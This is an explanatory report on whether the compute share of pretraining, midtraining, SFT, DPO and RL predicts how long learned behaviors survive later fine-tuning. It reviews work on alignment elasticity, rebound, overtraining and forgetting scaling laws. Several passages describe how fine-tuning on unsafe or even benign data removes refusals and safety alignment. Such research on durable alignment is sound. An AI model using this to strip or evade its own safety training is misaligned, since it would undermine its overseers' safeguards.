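# Does a Training Phase's Share of Compute Predict How Durable Its Behaviors Are?

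## What are the phases of training, and what does it mean for a behavior to last?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train a model in a sequence of phases of very unequal size, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. The model learns behaviors, such as declining to help with a crime or working through equations step by step, in one or more of these phases, and later training may weaken those behaviors. The question is whether the size of the phase in which a model learned a behavior, usually expressed as a share of all training computation, predicts how well the behavior survives.

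### The phases in order

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good running example because the institute released the data and settings for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a training sequence that is typical of current practice.

In pretraining, the first phase, the model receives trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. At each position, training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. Midtraining keeps this objective but uses different data, 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question answering, with some instructions and worked reasoning deliberately mixed in. The model then trains on long documents so that it can handle longer texts. This report counts that stage as part of midtraining.

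Everything after that is post-training, where the objective changes too. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example responses. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses, one better than the other. A common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and the update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely.

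All of these steps normally change the same weights, which is why later training can damage earlier learning. The phases differ in which tokens count toward the loss and in how strongly they limit changes to the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) ran the later phases of the older OLMo 2 model at the one-billion-parameter size. It trained the model on the whole text in midtraining but only on the assistant's side of the conversation in SFT. In RL, it added a small penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs had moved from those of a reference model. Ettinger and colleagues dropped that penalty for Olmo 3 to allow larger changes.

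### Four measures of size

The "size" of a phase can mean the number of tokens in it, the computation it uses, the number of updates it makes to the weights, or the total distance it moves the weights. A phase's relative size can differ greatly between these measures, as the Olmo 3 figures show, although people often treat them as one quantity.

For ordinary training there is a standard approximation. A model with P parameters (another word for weights) that trains on T tokens needs about

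C ≈ 6 × P × T

floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Running the network forward costs about two operations per parameter per token, and running it backward, to find out how each weight should change, costs about four.

RL also uses compute to generate its own training data. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts two operations per parameter per token to sample the answer, six to learn from it, and two more if a reference model also processes it. For a model with P parameters, each RL token therefore takes 8P or 10P operations, compared with 6P in pretraining.

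The table applies these formulas to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model Olmo 3 Think. The settings come from Ettinger and colleagues. The count of 18.7 billion RL tokens comes from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), an audit of the whole project's energy use.

| Phase | Tokens | Approximate FLOPs | Share | Updates | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
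| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion | 1.06 × 10²⁴ | 92.9% | 656,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Midtraining (two runs, averaged) | 2 × 100 billion | 3.8 × 10²² | 3.4% | 24,000 each | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long documents | 100 billion | 1.9 × 10²² | 1.7% | 12,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SFT (two runs, averaged) | 2 × 45 billion | 1.7 × 10²² | 1.5% | 11,000 each | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DPO | at most 3.3 billion | under 10²¹ | under 0.1% | 1,600 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
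| RL | 18.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 0.4% | 750 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

These are estimates, and the RL figure is probably low. Ettinger and colleagues discarded every group of answers that all received the same score, but generating those answers also took compute.

By this count, DPO and RL together make up about half a percent of the computation, but their share of hardware time is nearly 8 percent. Morrison and colleagues count about 1.12 million GPU-hours for the base model, including SFT, and 96,561 for the DPO and RL that followed. The difference comes from sampling, in which the model writes answers one token at a time. This uses the chips inefficiently, and the Olmo 3 answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. In a representative run, each RL step took about 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125. Generation accounted for 87 percent of the energy that DPO and RL used.

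Sampling does not change the model's weights, so an RL phase can use a large part of a compute budget while changing the model rather little. Two RL phases that use the same amount of compute can also differ in how much they change the model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) proposes splitting the RL budget into sampling, policy updates and reward evaluation for similar reasons. Under a fixed budget, a larger model also gets fewer updates because each token takes more compute.

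Of the four measures, the distance the weights move is the hardest to estimate from a training budget. With the Adam family of optimizers, which most developers use, one update moves each weight by an amount on the order of the learning rate. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates therefore gives a rough upper bound on the movement. For RL on Olmo 3 Think, the bound is 750 × 0.000002, or 0.0015 per weight. For pretraining it is above 200, though no weight actually moves that far because most steps cancel one another. Pretraining was about 11 times as large as DPO and RL combined in GPU-hours. Compared with RL alone, it was about 220 times as large in FLOPs, 290 times in tokens and 870 times in updates, and its upper bound on movement was more than 100,000 times as high. Because these ratios differ so much, anyone who claims that durability depends on a phase's size needs to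 specify the measure.

None of the four accounts for the training objective, either. Ettinger and colleagues trained a smaller Olmo 3 checkpoint on the same good responses in two ways. Training it to imitate the responses lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while using them as the preferred responses in DPO pairs raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

The size of a phase is also different from the amount of data that taught a given behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added about 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems to a pretraining run of 500 billion. Those documents were 1 percent of the phase, but they contained more text than the entire SFT phase, which had about 4 billion tokens.

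### How large has RL become?

RL began as a small addition to pretraining. *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* reports that developers began scaling it up in late 2024 to improve reasoning. By January 2026, the laboratories were intensely focused on expanding it, according to *RL environments and RL for science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026).

Few published reports give each training phase's share of compute, and the shares they give range widely. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an open model, is at the low end, with all of post-training taking about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours and about 0.6 percent of the FLOPs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for RL, about 1.4 percent of the recorded training time, and 17,205 for SFT, nearly a third. However, that project continued the pretraining of an existing model, and its total excludes the original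 pretraining. Including it would shrink both shares.

Olmo 3's share is higher and depends on the release. After the first version came out, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. That took roughly 113,000 GPU-hours, more than Morrison and colleagues record for all of Olmo 3 Think's DPO and RL.

Composer 1.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, is an extreme case. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports second-hand that Cursor disclosed using more compute for RL on this model than was used to pretrain its base. If that is right, pretraining usually uses more compute than RL, but not always.

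Some larger figures include experiments as well as the final run. Morrison and colleagues put RL at 17 percent of all computation for the Olmo 3 family, but 82 percent of the family's total computation went to development, meaning trial runs, failures and searches for good settings. Development took more than 90 percent of the computation in each post-training phase and 68.5 percent in pretraining, so including it inflates post-training's share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Discarded experiments may have taught the developers something, but they did not train the released weights, so a comparison with durability should count only the computation that did.

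Denain and Wu also assume that RL uses its chips less efficiently than pretraining, so RL's share of spending overstates its share of FLOPs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* calls the data on RL scaling thin, which seems fair. The direction is clear enough, but no single figure for 2026 is very reliable.

Research has not settled how the share will change. In experiments with small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share for RL rose from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to about 28 percent at 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives a best share that first rises with the budget and then falls, with pretraining always the largest phase. Both papers define the best split as the one that gives the best performance at the end of training, which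 may not be the split whose results last longest.

### Measuring whether a behavior lasts

Durability is how much of a behavior remains after a stated amount and kind of later training. In the basic test, researchers teach a model the behavior, train it on something else, and measure what is left.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, give a clean version. They pretrained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on a target such as writing about music or following instructions. Last came 200 million tokens of something different, chemistry for example. Their measure is loss, the model's average error in predicting held-out text, so lower is better. Write L_im for the loss on the target immediately after the second stage, and L_ret for the loss on the same target after the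 third. Then

forgetting = L_ret − L_im.

Both terms are necessary, because two models can have the same L_im and very different L_ret.

With a tiny learning rate in the third stage, the model would keep the old skill perfectly but learn no chemistry, and it would be a mistake to call that durability. Feng and colleagues therefore repeat this stage at several learning rates and compare how much of the old skill remains at equal success on the new task. They measure the skill with loss, which changes smoothly, whereas the accuracy of such small models is noisy and close to chance. For a behavior like refusal, however, people care about how often the model refuses. That rate can stay near 100 percent while the underlying preference weakens, and then drop suddenly.

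Ordinary pipelines contain rough versions of the same test. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct model scored 42.2 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat quality, after SFT. DPO raised the score to 69.7, and RL then lowered it to 59.8. The model lost part of its gain from DPO during a phase with orders of magnitude fewer updates than pretraining. This is not a clean experiment, because the RL data also included general chat.

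How long a behavior lasts depends heavily on what the later training is. Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data unrelated to the behavior being studied, such as chemistry text for a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. The catastrophic forgetting that Feng and colleagues study, where new learning destroys old learning as a side effect, happens during benign fine-tuning. Training aimed at removal targets the behavior directly, for instance with examples of the model complying with dangerous requests. A behavior might withstand a great deal of benign fine-tuning but almost no training aimed at removal, so results from one can't be substituted for results from the other. Saying that a behavior "persists" therefore means little without specifying what training it persisted through.

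Later training can erase a behavior or only stop the model from expressing it. Suppose a model learns to answer in French, then trains on English conversations and stops using French. It may have lost the ability, or it may have become much more likely to choose English. We can't distinguish these cases with the three-stage test alone, because it measures only the model's outputs.

Three further checks can help show whether the French behavior is dormant or gone. First, an experimenter can change the prompt and see whether French returns. Second, they can retrain the model briefly on French and compare its speed with that of a control model that never learned French. If the first model recovers much faster, some effect of its earlier training survived. Without the control, fast recovery might only mean that French is easy to learn. Third, they can look for traces of the behavior in the network's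 internal activity, though finding a trace does not prove that the model would ever act on it. The distinction matters in practice because a dormant good behavior may take little training to restore, and a dormant bad one may come back. It is also relevant to elasticity, the reported tendency of a fine-tuned model to return toward its pretraining distribution under further training.

### Three accounts, and why ordinary models cannot decide between them

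There are three simple, competing accounts of why some behaviors last longer than others. In the data-volume account, behaviors learned from more data last longer. In the primacy account, behaviors learned earlier last longer, and in the recency account, the most recent training dominates.

Suppose one phase teaches behavior A and a later phase teaches a conflicting behavior B. The table shows which behavior would prevail under each account.

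| Design | Data-volume | Primacy | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large phase teaches A, then small phase teaches B | A | A | B |
| Small phase teaches A, then large phase teaches B | B | A | B |
| Equal phases teach A, then B | No prediction | A | B |

The first row is the ordinary pipeline, where the data-volume and primacy accounts predict the same result. If pretraining's behaviors last longer, the cause could be either its size or its coming first. Reversing the sizes, as in the second row, separates those two accounts, but data volume and recency then predict the same result. Both designs are needed to tell all three apart. Composer 1.5 is a rare commercial model that belongs in the second row, if the report about it is accurate.

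Arguments about durability often don't separate a phase's size from its place in the training order. Tice and colleagues, for example, reason that since pretraining typically has most of the computation and data, tendencies that a model acquires early may be hard to overwrite. This draws a conclusion about order from a premise about size. The inference needs its own evidence, though it looks natural because the largest phase nearly always comes first in current models.

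Training phases differ in more than size and order. In Olmo 3, pretraining also had the highest learning rate, 300 times that of RL and more than 8,000 times that of DPO. Its data were by far the most varied, with trillions of tokens from across the web, compared with about 105,000 prompts in four domains for RL. It started from random weights, while every later phase started from an already trained network. Minor settings also change between phases. In the OLMo 2 study, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights toward zero, was 0.1 in midtraining, zero in SFT and DPO, and 0.01 in RL. If a behavior from pretraining outlives one from RL, any of these differences could be the reason.

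A controlled experiment has to change one of these factors and hold the others fixed, for example by moving the same documents from late to early without changing their number or the learning rate. But a behavior learned earlier also goes through more training before anyone measures it, so the move changes both the order and the amount of later training. If the early version does worse, the extra training may be the reason. If it does better, the case for primacy is stronger than it would seem from the raw numbers alone, because the behavior Iasted through more training.

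## Do models hold on to whatever they saw most of?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the most developed argument for the data-volume account in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that models are elastic in two ways. A pretrained model is hard to move away from its original distribution of outputs (resistance), and a fine-tuned model goes back quickly when someone trains it in the opposite direction (rebound). They attribute this to the volume of pretraining data, which is far larger than that of the alignment data (the examples that teach a model to be safe or helpful). Later training should then do far more damage to what the model learned from the smaller set.

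*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends this idea to single training examples. According to the paper, examples contribute most to a return to earlier behavior when the aligned model assigns their answers a low probability, because these examples produce the largest gradients.

### Training as compression

Ji and colleagues start from the standard result in information theory that a model good at predicting text can also compress it. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The average number of bits per token is the training loss in different units, so lowering the loss is the same task as shortening the compressed file.

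They then simplify heavily. Every text becomes a string of zeros and ones. A dataset becomes a tree in which each path from the root is a possible text and each branch carries the frequency of that continuation. A model of limited size can store only the top layers of the tree, and a larger model stores more of them. When the model trains on two datasets, D₁ and D₂, the probability it stores for each branch is the average of the two datasets' own probabilities, weighted by their sizes:

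p = (|D₁| × p₁ + |D₂| × p₂) / (|D₁| + |D₂|)

Suppose the pretraining data have 550 billion tokens and the alignment data have 4 billion. In the pretraining data, a certain dangerous request is followed by "Sure" 90 percent of the time and "Sorry" 10 percent of the time. In the alignment data, the proportions are reversed. The stored probability of "Sorry" is then (550 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.9) / 554, or about 10.6 percent, so the alignment data raised it by only about 0.6 percentage points.

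### The elasticity theorem

The theorem adds a third dataset, D₃, which stands for a small amount of later fine-tuning. Write k for |D₁| / |D₂|, which is very large, and l for |D₃| / |D₂|, which is very small. Ji and colleagues conclude that as l grows, the model's fit to both original datasets gets worse, and that

rate of change for D₂ = Θ(k × rate of change for D₁)

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". In the example, k is 550 / 4, or about 137. If we ignore the constant factor, the fit to the alignment data should degrade about 137 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data.

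They compare this to two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair puts the same force on each spring, and by Hooke's law each one stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, and the change in KL divergence between the model and that dataset corresponds to the stretch. With the numbers above, a pull that stretches the pretraining spring by one millimeter stretches the alignment spring by about 14 centimeters.

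The main difficulty is that the theorem assumes the model fits D₁, D₂ and D₃ together, as if they were shuffled before training, whereas real training is sequential. In the example, the joint model refuses the dangerous request 10.6 percent of the time, while a model trained on the alignment data last would refuse at close to that data's own rate of 90 percent. The theorem gives the same answer whatever the order of the phases, so it can't be evidence for data volume over primacy or recency.

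The spring analogy has the same weakness. Both springs keep pulling, but during ordinary fine-tuning the pretraining data no longer contribute to the loss. If the model does drift back toward its pretraining distribution, the cause must lie in the weights that pretraining produced. The theorem doesn't describe weights or how training changes them.

There also appears to be an error in the theorem itself, which a short calculation brings out. The weighted average above is the distribution that minimizes the total loss over both datasets. At a minimum, a very small change leaves the total the same, so

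550 × ΔL₁ + 4 × ΔL₂ = 0

where ΔL₁ and ΔL₂ are the changes in average loss on the pretraining and alignment data. One of them has to fall when the other rises, whereas in the theorem both fits get worse. (The proof replaces kx₁ + x₂ with kx₁ at one step, and the term this drops is as large as the final result.)

The factor of 137 still holds after the correction. If training on D₃ lowers the probability of "Sorry" by a tenth of a percentage point, the loss on the alignment data rises by about 0.0084 and the loss on the pretraining data falls by about 0.00006. If D₃ consists mostly of refusals, the alignment loss falls instead and the pretraining loss rises. So even in this idealized setting, which behavior suffers depends on the content of the later data, and the dataset sizes determine only the ratio between the two changes in loss.

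Ji and colleagues name a different assumption as their main theoretical limitation. They assume that the probabilities in each tree follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare, and that its parameters are the same for every dataset. Web text and a narrow set of safety examples may not share those parameters.

### Testing resistance and rebound

The experiments don't depend on the theorem. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on a dataset divided into three equal parts, saved a checkpoint after each part, and collected each checkpoint's answers to held-out prompts. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones ("forward") and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones ("inverse"), and compared the training losses. If fine-tuned models tend to return to their earlier behavior, inverse training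 should be easier and have a lower loss.

They did this with Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 8 billion, using a general instruction dataset (Alpaca), a truthfulness dataset (TruthfulQA) and a safety dataset (BeaverTails). The inverse loss was lower in all 27 comparisons. The size of the gap varied a great deal:

| Model and data | Checkpoints | Inverse loss | Forward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
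| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 2 and 3 | 0.2268 | 0.3229 |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 1 and 3 | 0.1666 | 0.2346 |
| Llama 2 13B, BeaverTails | 2 and 3 | 0.2320 | 0.2327 |
| Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA | 2 and 3 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 |

The result held in all 27 comparisons, but it has other possible explanations. The inverse direction returns the later checkpoint to a state it has already been in, while the forward direction takes the earlier checkpoint to a new one. The two directions also use different target texts, and one checkpoint's answers may be easier to predict than another's. All three checkpoints come from fine-tuning, so none of the comparisons measures a return to the pretrained model, which is the effect that elasticity refers to.

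In the rebound experiments, which bear more directly on this question, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive examples, and then on 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 negative ones. The positive and negative examples were favorable and hostile film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe replies in the other. Models trained on more positive examples started the second stage with better scores but lost them faster. Scores dropped steeply at first and then leveled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretraining distribution. They found the same pattern when they used DPO for the second stage, and when they reversed the order of the positive and negative examples.

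This second stage is training aimed at removal, in the terms used earlier. A model trained on hostile reviews will write hostile reviews whether or not anything draws it back toward pretraining. Some of the faster drop may reflect the higher starting score, which left more room to fall. Still, the results show that ten times as many positive examples did not make the behavior more resistant to reversal. This counts against a simple data-volume account, at least within fine-tuning, because the behavior with more training was lost faster.

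Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation of rebound that does not mention the size of the pretraining data. They work out how one step of SFT changes the probability of an aligned reply and split the change into two parts. One part depends on the new training data. The other depends only on the model's current outputs and on how an update for one token carries over to others. In the simplest case they consider, this second part is

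rebound = −a × n₊ + (1 − a) × n₋

where a is the probability that the reply will be aligned, and n₊ and n₋ measure how narrow the model's aligned and unaligned replies are. (A model that always refuses in the same words has a high n₊.) If both narrowness terms equal 0.5, the rebound is −0.45 for a model that is aligned 95 percent of the time and +0.45 for one that is aligned 5 percent of the time. A strongly misaligned model should therefore be as easy to reverse as a strongly aligned one.

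Huang and colleagues' experiments fit this theory. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B and other models on misaligned answers, only a few steps of benign training sharply reduced the misalignment rate. They also built four safety datasets of increasing variety, from a single fixed refusal template to refusals in many styles. Among models that had reached the same level of safety, those trained on the narrower datasets lost it faster, whether the next stage used unsafe answers or Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety. The Alpaca result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because every model had already trained on Alpaca before the safety stage. The researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so their evidence is that the models' behavior matches the theory's qualitative predictions.

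They then added a third stage. After reversing the alignment until the model scored about as it had before any alignment, they trained it on the alignment data again. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster. So a model can return to its old behavior and still differ from the original model. Huang and colleagues point out that elasticity alone does not explain this.

### Does rebound grow with model size and pretraining data?

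If data volume causes rebound, rebound should grow with more pretraining. Ji and colleagues tested this with checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. They gave each checkpoint the same positive and negative training. With more pretraining, the first decline was faster and the later decline slower. Additional checkpoints at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 trillion tokens showed the same ordering. They saw a similar trend with model size in Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and rebound still occurred at 72 billion.

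The Qwen result is hard to count as support for the theorem, because the ratio k does not include model size. Larger models also tend to learn more from a given number of examples, and that would include the negative ones.

The TinyLlama result is the most direct evidence in the paper, and it is in the predicted direction. But developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so a later checkpoint has trained at a lower rate as well as on more tokens. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, identify this as a confounder in their own comparisons of public checkpoints. Ji and colleagues also tested only the direction of the effect, not its size. The theorem implies that the disproportion between the two datasets grows by the same factor as k, which would make it ten times as large at 1.0 trillion tokens as at 0.1 trillion.

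### Longer pretraining can make abilities more fragile

In a related study, Springer and colleagues got a result that seems to point the other way. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations meant to be helpful and harmless. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3 percent on AlpacaEval and about 2 percent on ARC, a set of science questions. On several benchmarks it did only about as well as the model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its pretraining had in effect brought no benefit there.

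They call this catastrophic overtraining. They trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. To keep the learning rate from confounding the results, they gave each model its own complete schedule, ending at a learning rate of zero. Then they disturbed the weights in two ways and measured how much worse each model became at predicting web text.

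Springer and colleagues first added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more damage the same noise did, which they call progressive sensitivity. They found the same trend when they replaced the noise with fine-tuning on mathematics, code or question answering at a fixed learning rate. Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so training on more tokens still gives a better model after a disturbance such as noise or fine-tuning. Past a certain point, sensitivity grows faster than the model improves, and more tokens give a worse model after the disturbance. This point comes earlier when the disturbance is larger.

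Even with the best learning rate for each fine-tuning task, very long pretraining led to worse predictions of web text after fine-tuning on four of the six tasks shown. A smaller rate could delay the damage, but the model then learned less of the new task.

They also give a proof for a much simpler system, a two-layer network without nonlinearities. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Let σ be the strength of the next feature and s the size of the noise term. Learning the feature lowers the error by σ², but it also creates a new direction in which noise can do harm, at a cost of s × σ. The error after the noise therefore changes by at least

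(s − σ) × σ

With s at 0.5, a strong feature with σ = 2 lowers the error by up to 3, while a weak one with σ = 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. Since the network learns the weak features last, training long enough makes the disturbed network worse.

It is unclear how far this applies to current models. OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter by the end of pretraining, and the smallest models in the controlled runs had seen even more. Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at up to 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 430 per parameter. Olmo 3 Think had seen about 170 per parameter. The effect may be real but matter mostly for small models with very long training.

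### What makes a long-trained model fragile?

Later work suggests that the number of tokens is only part of the explanation. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for small changes to the weights:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

Curvature, or sharpness, is how steeply the pretraining loss rises as the weights move away from their values at the end of pretraining. Moving the weights the same distance raises the loss much more in a narrow valley of the loss surface than in a wide, flat one.

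To test whether flatter valleys reduce forgetting, researchers pretrained models with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. They pretrained a 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens and then trained it on code. Its pretraining loss rose by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 with the usual optimizer when both versions did equally well on code, so SAM reduced forgetting by 80 percent with the same number of tokens. The gap between the optimizers widened as pretraining got longer, and it remained when the researchers compared models with equal pretraining loss.

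They also applied SAM to a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, using it only for 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Compared with ordinary midtraining, this reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics problems by 31 percent and the damage from rounding the weights to 4 bits by 40 percent. The midtraining made up little more than 1 percent of the tokens (SAM roughly doubles the compute per token), but changing the training method for that phase made a large difference to how well the model's abilities survived.

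The learning rate seems to matter for the same reason. Gradient descent tends to settle in regions whose curvature (sharpness) is about 2 divided by the learning rate, so lowering the rate lets the model move into sharper ones. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) estimated sharpness at checkpoints throughout the pretraining of five models. For two of these, SmolLM3 3B and Apertus 8B, the learning rate was constant for most of the run and fell only near the end. Their sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once it began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

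Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning rate decay, not the token budget alone, drives overtraining, though they say their evidence doesn't establish cause. I would not rule out the token budget, because Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero in all their controlled runs, and models trained on more tokens were still more sensitive.

Limited capacity may also cause forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A small model that trains for long enough fills up, and it can then learn something new only by overwriting something old. Marek, Cho and colleagues pretrained two versions of a 6-million-parameter model, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000. They then fine-tuned both on Spanish while penalizing any change in their predictions on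 text like the pretraining data. The first version improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, however strong the penalty. Capacity can't explain all forgetting, since Watts and colleagues changed the amount of forgetting without changing the size of the model or its data.

### Do the two results conflict?

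Springer and colleagues found that a given disturbance does more harm to a model's pretrained abilities when the model was pretrained on more data. The spring analogy predicts less harm, because more pretraining data should make the pretraining spring stiffer.

The two accounts do not conflict on fine-tuned behavior. If a long-trained model is more sensitive to any change in its weights, the same negative examples should also remove a fine-tuned behavior faster, which is what Ji and colleagues saw in TinyLlama. This extends Springer and colleagues' idea beyond their data, because they did not test the removal of a fine-tuned behavior. Still, the TinyLlama result fits progressive sensitivity about as well as it fits elasticity.

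| As pretraining gets longer, the same later training should... | Elasticity | Progressive sensitivity | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| damage pretrained abilities | less | more | more (Springer and colleagues) |
| remove fine-tuned behavior | faster | faster | faster at first (Ji and colleagues) |

Sensitivity is the better explanation on this evidence because it covers both rows, but it doesn't rule out all of the data-volume account. Springer and colleagues didn't compare how durable pretrained abilities and alignment are, so alignment may well be the more fragile of the two in most models. Their results count against the narrower claim that adding pretraining data makes what a model learns from it harder to dislodge. A lasting effect from a small set of documents would also be hard to explain by data volume alone.

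### Scaling laws for forgetting

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from factors such as its size and the amount of training data. If the size of pretraining determined how durable behaviors are, we would expect it to appear in scaling laws for forgetting.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how forgetting scales with fine-tuning. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on either instructions or recent news articles, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The paper measures forgetting by how far the fine-tuned model's predictions on encyclopedia text departed from the original model's. Forgetting rose almost linearly as the fine-tuning loss fell, and it followed a power law in the number of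 trained parameters and the number of updates.

The same experiments included an early measurement of lost refusals. The original model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests. It refused 24 after training on news and 16 after training on instructions. Neither dataset was aimed at safety, and training lasted only 260 updates. The halving of refusals after instruction training is a large effect, though 50 prompts is a small sample.

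Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters at a range of learning rates and found that, at equal fine-tuning loss, lower rates preserved more of the original abilities. This makes an earlier conclusion by Kalajdzievski look too pessimistic. Kalajdzievski found that a given level of performance on the new task came with a given amount of forgetting, and concluded that stopping early or training fewer parameters could not avoid it. Kalajdzievski also used only one pretrained model, so this relationship could not account for the amount of pretraining.

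Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, used five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, with 300,000 to 30 million tokens of each, and mixed in between 0 and 5 percent of pretraining data as replay. Their law for the pretraining loss after fine-tuning is

L = L₀ + A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

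L₀ is the pretraining loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens available, N is the number of parameters, and p is the fraction of replay. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. The average error was about half a percent.

For scientific papers, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and B is 544. With these values, using ten times as much fine-tuning data doubles the middle term, and doubling the model size cuts it by 40 percent. For 30 million tokens of papers and no replay, the formula gives a rise in pretraining loss of about 0.68 for the smallest model and 0.11 for the largest. One percent replay reduces the middle term as much as making the model 6.4 times as large, and it lowers the smallest model's rise to about 0.22.

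The constant E is about 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text, so the loss rises a little even when the "fine-tuning" data are just more pretraining data. Bethune and colleagues attribute this rise to the learning rate, which is higher in fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and undoes some of the benefit of having lowered it. New data overwriting the old therefore doesn't explain all of what looks like forgetting.

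This law has no separate variable for the amount of pretraining. Bethune and colleagues pretrained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter, to save compute and match common practice, so their larger models also had more pretraining data. The benefit that the formula attributes to N could therefore come from either the extra parameters or the extra data. Marek and colleagues varied the two separately. For a model of fixed size, more pretraining led to more forgetting, and among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. This suggests that the benefit comes from the parameters.

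Replay is also the one case that resembles the theorem's joint dataset, since the model trains on old and new data together. In a typical run of the smallest model, about 600,000 replayed tokens prevented most of the forgetting, after pretraining on 5.1 billion. The old data made up only 1 percent of the mixture, so the new data should have far outweighed them if volume decided the outcome. Marek and colleagues found that replaying text the model had generated itself before fine-tuning worked as well.

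## Why does the latest training often win?

The recency account starts from catastrophic forgetting, the often abrupt loss of old learning when a network trains on a new task. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 as catastrophic interference. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, give the standard explanation that training a network to meet the objective for task B changes weights that matter for task A.

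### The new loss contains nothing about the old task

Write θ for the weights, η for the learning rate and L_B for the loss on the new data. In its plainest form, gradient descent repeats one rule:

θ_new = θ_old − η × ∇L_B

The gradient ∇L_B gives the slope of the new loss with respect to each weight. The old loss, L_A, does not appear in the rule at all. A small step changes it by approximately

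ΔL_A ≈ −η × (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

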